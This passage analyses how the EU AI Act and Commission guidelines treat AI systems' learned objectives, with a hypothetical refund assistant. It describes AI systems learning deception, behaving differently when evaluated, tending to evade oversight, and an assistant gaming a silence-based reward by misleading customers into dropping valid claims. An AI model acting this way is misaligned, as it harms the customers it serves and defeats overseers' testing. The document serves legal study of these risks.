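Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) has nearly the same wording on objective and effect for systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

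The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing them since 2 August 2026, according to a Commission review published by the Council of the European Union. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The text does not specify whose objective it means. The European Commission does so in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are separate from its guidelines on the definition and, like them, non-binding. Under these guidelines, the objective may be pursued by the provider, by the deployer, or "by the system itself within the implicit objectives it may pursue". A footnote cites Article 3(1) and adds that these implicit objectives may include manipulative or deceptive ones that nobody explicitly programmed.

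This is the clearest official statement that a system can have objectives of its own. The guidelines on the definition only call objectives "internal to the system", whereas here the Commission lists the system alongside the provider and the deployer as something that can pursue an objective. The Commission also uses the clause to interpret another part of the Act, so the clause matters for more than classification.

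The Commission explains how such an objective could arise. A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because the people who rate its answers score them highly. It may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance on the task its developers set. For example, a system may recognise when it is under evaluation, suspend its undesired behaviour and resume it afterwards. In each case the ban can apply "without any human intending" the manipulation or deception.

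The Commission gives two examples of techniques deployed "with the objective" of distorting behaviour. One is a chatbot designed to lead users into harmful financial decisions through advertisements that flash brief images or exploit their emotional dependency. The Commission calls these techniques "a design feature". The other is a system deployed to impersonate somebody. People chose the manipulation in the first example and probably in the second, so neither illustrates an objective that belongs only to the system.

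#### What "effect" changes

An authority rarely needs to establish the system's objective, because the system's effect is enough for the ban to apply. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot intended by its provider to promote a healthy lifestyle. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies even if the provider intended none of this. The authority would have to show that the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, and that the provider failed to take suitable precautions.

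Proving an objective would not save the authority much work either, because it would still have to establish the technique, the impaired decision and the likely harm. It would help most where a system clearly has the objective of distorting behaviour but there is little evidence that it succeeds. Even then, the Commission does not require the effects to have occurred, only sufficient indication that they are likely or that the system can produce them. Few authorities would try to prove an objective, given how hard it is to prove a learned goal.

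The word "purposefully" is more troublesome because "effect" qualifies the distortion, not the technique. A system could therefore have the effect of distorting behaviour without using a purposefully manipulative technique. The Commission tries to cover such systems by including techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, regardless of anyone's intent. It excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is likely.

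Telling an aim from an incidental by-product is close to asking what the system's goal is. A shopping assistant may press one customer to hurry through an accident of phrasing, but the pressure is hard to call incidental if the assistant presses each customer in whatever way works on them. This is the one place in the Act where evidence of a learned goal could plausibly affect the outcome. An authority may be able to avoid the issue by relying on deception, since the Commission treats "deceptive techniques" as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply. On that reading, false information that has the effect of deceiving people can be enough. However, the grammar of Article 5(1)(a) also allows "purposefully" to modify both "manipulative" and "deceptive", and the Commission says that the bans should be read narrowly.

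Recital 29 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says that neither the provider nor the deployer needs to intend significant harm for the ban on manipulative techniques to apply. The Commission's guidelines agree and add that the system need not intend harm either. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's blog post, is hard to reconcile with the recital because it reports that the provider or deployer must intend to cause significant harm when the technique is purposefully manipulative.

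#### The bans of 2026

The newest bans avoid the word "objective" altogether. They cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and were set to take effect from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. In the amending law, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, there are two ways for a provider to break them:

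- Generating the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

For a deployer, the test is whether it uses the system for the purpose of generating the material. Legislators in 2026 had access to the Commission's remarks about a system's own objectives but still based the tests on people's purposes and foreseeable outcomes. The term "reproducible" is especially useful because an engineer can check whether a system produces an image again under the same conditions without a theory of what the system is trying to achieve.

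### What a system is "designed to optimise for"

The Act's rules on technical documentation come closest to requiring providers to disclose a training target. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what providers of high-risk systems must record. Point 1 includes the intended purpose, and point 2 includes the main design choices, the assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Because the two entries are separate, a provider cannot assume that describing the intended purpose also describes the training target.

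For the warehouse robot, the first entry would be moving picked goods in indoor warehouses, and the second would be the number of items dropped into the packing bin. Comparing the two could reveal that the reward does not depend on whether the item is the right one. Neither entry would include the robot's habit of heading for yellow, because nobody designed it to do that. The habit might belong under point 3, which covers "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but only if the provider could have foreseen it.

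The documentation could still help an investigator find the habit. Annex IV also requires the provider to describe the training data, how it selected them, and its testing procedures, and to include dated test reports. If a report described every bin as yellow, the investigator would have reason to test the system with bins of other colours. The provider must finish the documentation before it sells the system, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years. The documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, so customers may never see it.

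A company can easily be vague about what its system is "designed to optimise for". Suppose it trains a chatbot to earn high scores from a model fitted to people's rankings of answers. The company could write "helpful and accurate answers", which describes the designer's purpose, or "the score from our ranking model", which describes the training target. Only the second identifies what training raised, though an authority would also need to know how the company collected the rankings. Annex IV does not specify which kind of answer is sufficient.

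Similar wording applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page sets out the documentation for these models, including what the model "is designed to optimise for". This duty is already in force, unlike those for high-risk systems. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, dates the provisions on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025.

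Many companies that make such models follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to drawing up model documentation, keeping it up to date and giving relevant information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. This commitment covers what Annex XI requires of every provider of a general-purpose model and adds no duty to find out what a model has learned to pursue.

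### Models with systemic risk

The Act comes closer to addressing learned goals in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers have extra duties. As Nannini and colleagues explain, a model enters this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it. Again, the test does not involve the model's objectives.

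The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks that such models could pose, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The phrase about alignment fits the idea of a learned goal well, because a model can only fail to match human intent if something about the model can be compared with that intent. It also avoids a limitation in the OECD's memorandum, which defines misalignment only for explicit objectives. But the recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches" and does not specify whose intent counts when the developer, the customer and the user want different things.

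The binding text, in the second part of Annex XI, requires less. Providers of these models must describe, where applicable, their adversarial testing and their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". A description of what a provider did to align a model does not establish whether the model ended up with the intended goals. The provider's evaluation results, also part of the documentation, may or may not show this.

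The Code's Safety and Security chapter goes further by listing loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories have to consider, and model propensities among the sources of such risks. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. It is very close to a learned goal, but it need not be directed at any outcome. A habit of inventing facts, for example, is a propensity but hardly a goal. A company that takes the chapter seriously has to investigate what its model tends to do, including behavior that nobody designed. The company can report a tendency to evade oversight without deciding whether the model "wants" to evade it.

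### An assistant that discourages refunds

Suppose a software company sells retailers a customer service assistant. According to the manual, the assistant answers questions and processes refunds. During training, the assistant earned a point whenever a customer did not write again within a day, which the company took as a sign that the problem was solved. Of every 100 customers with a refund claim, 60 do not write again if the assistant helps them, and 80 do not if it tells them that claims take months and usually fail. The second response earns more points on average, so the assistant learns to discourage claims.

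The designer wanted the system to solve customers' problems, but the training target was for customers to go silent. The system's learned goal, if it counts as a goal, is for customers to give up. As in the Commission's example of an office assistant, the system's objectives differ from its intended purpose, but here the difference costs customers money. Several sets of rules could apply.

| Rules | Do they apply? | What an authority would look at |
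|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | yes | whether customers were informed |
| High-risk duties, including Annex IV | only if the assistant takes part in decisions such as those on credit or insurance | the intended purpose and the risks |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model (Annex XI) | to the maker of the underlying model, if there is one | whether the documentation is complete |
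| Ban on manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) | if significant harm is likely | the techniques, their objective or effect, and the harm |
| EU law on unfair commercial practices | yes | the likely influence on an average consumer |

The first two rows follow the classification by Nannini and colleagues, whose examples include an agent that processes refunds. An ordinary shop's assistant is not high-risk, so the seller does not have to prepare the documentation in Annex IV. Nobody has to record for the authorities that training rewarded silence, although that fact would explain most of the problem. If another company made the underlying model, its Annex XI documentation would not supply this information, because that company would describe its own training and might not know that silence was rewarded.

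The ban on manipulation fits the assistant's behaviour fairly well. Telling a customer that valid claims usually fail is misleading, and the customer may drop a claim as a result. An authority could rely on this effect without deciding whether the assistant had the objective of stopping claims. Showing significant harm would be harder. If 10,000 customers each lose €40, the total is €400,000, but the Commission says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". The number of victims is relevant but would probably not be enough. A customer in debt who gives up a €3,000 refund for a cancelled holiday is a much stronger case.

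If the harm was significant, the seller might argue that the discouragement was incidental. The authority could point to the misleading statements or ask what the seller had done to prevent them. The Commission expects authorities to consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took precautions. A simple precaution would have been to test before release how many of a batch of valid claims the assistant accepted. The result would be informative even without agreement on the assistant's objectives.

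Consumer law, which the AI Act leaves in force, offers an easier route. According to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, a misleading practice breaches the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Under the directive, such decisions include whether to exercise a contractual right. An authority does not need to prove significant harm or that any customer's behaviour changed. The retailer could therefore be in breach because of what its assistant told customers, much as it would be if an employee had said the same thing.

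None of these rules requires a finding about the assistant's goals, but the engineers who have to repair it may need one. If they only forbid it to tell customers that claims usually fail, it may start asking for more and more paperwork, because that also makes some customers give up and stop writing.
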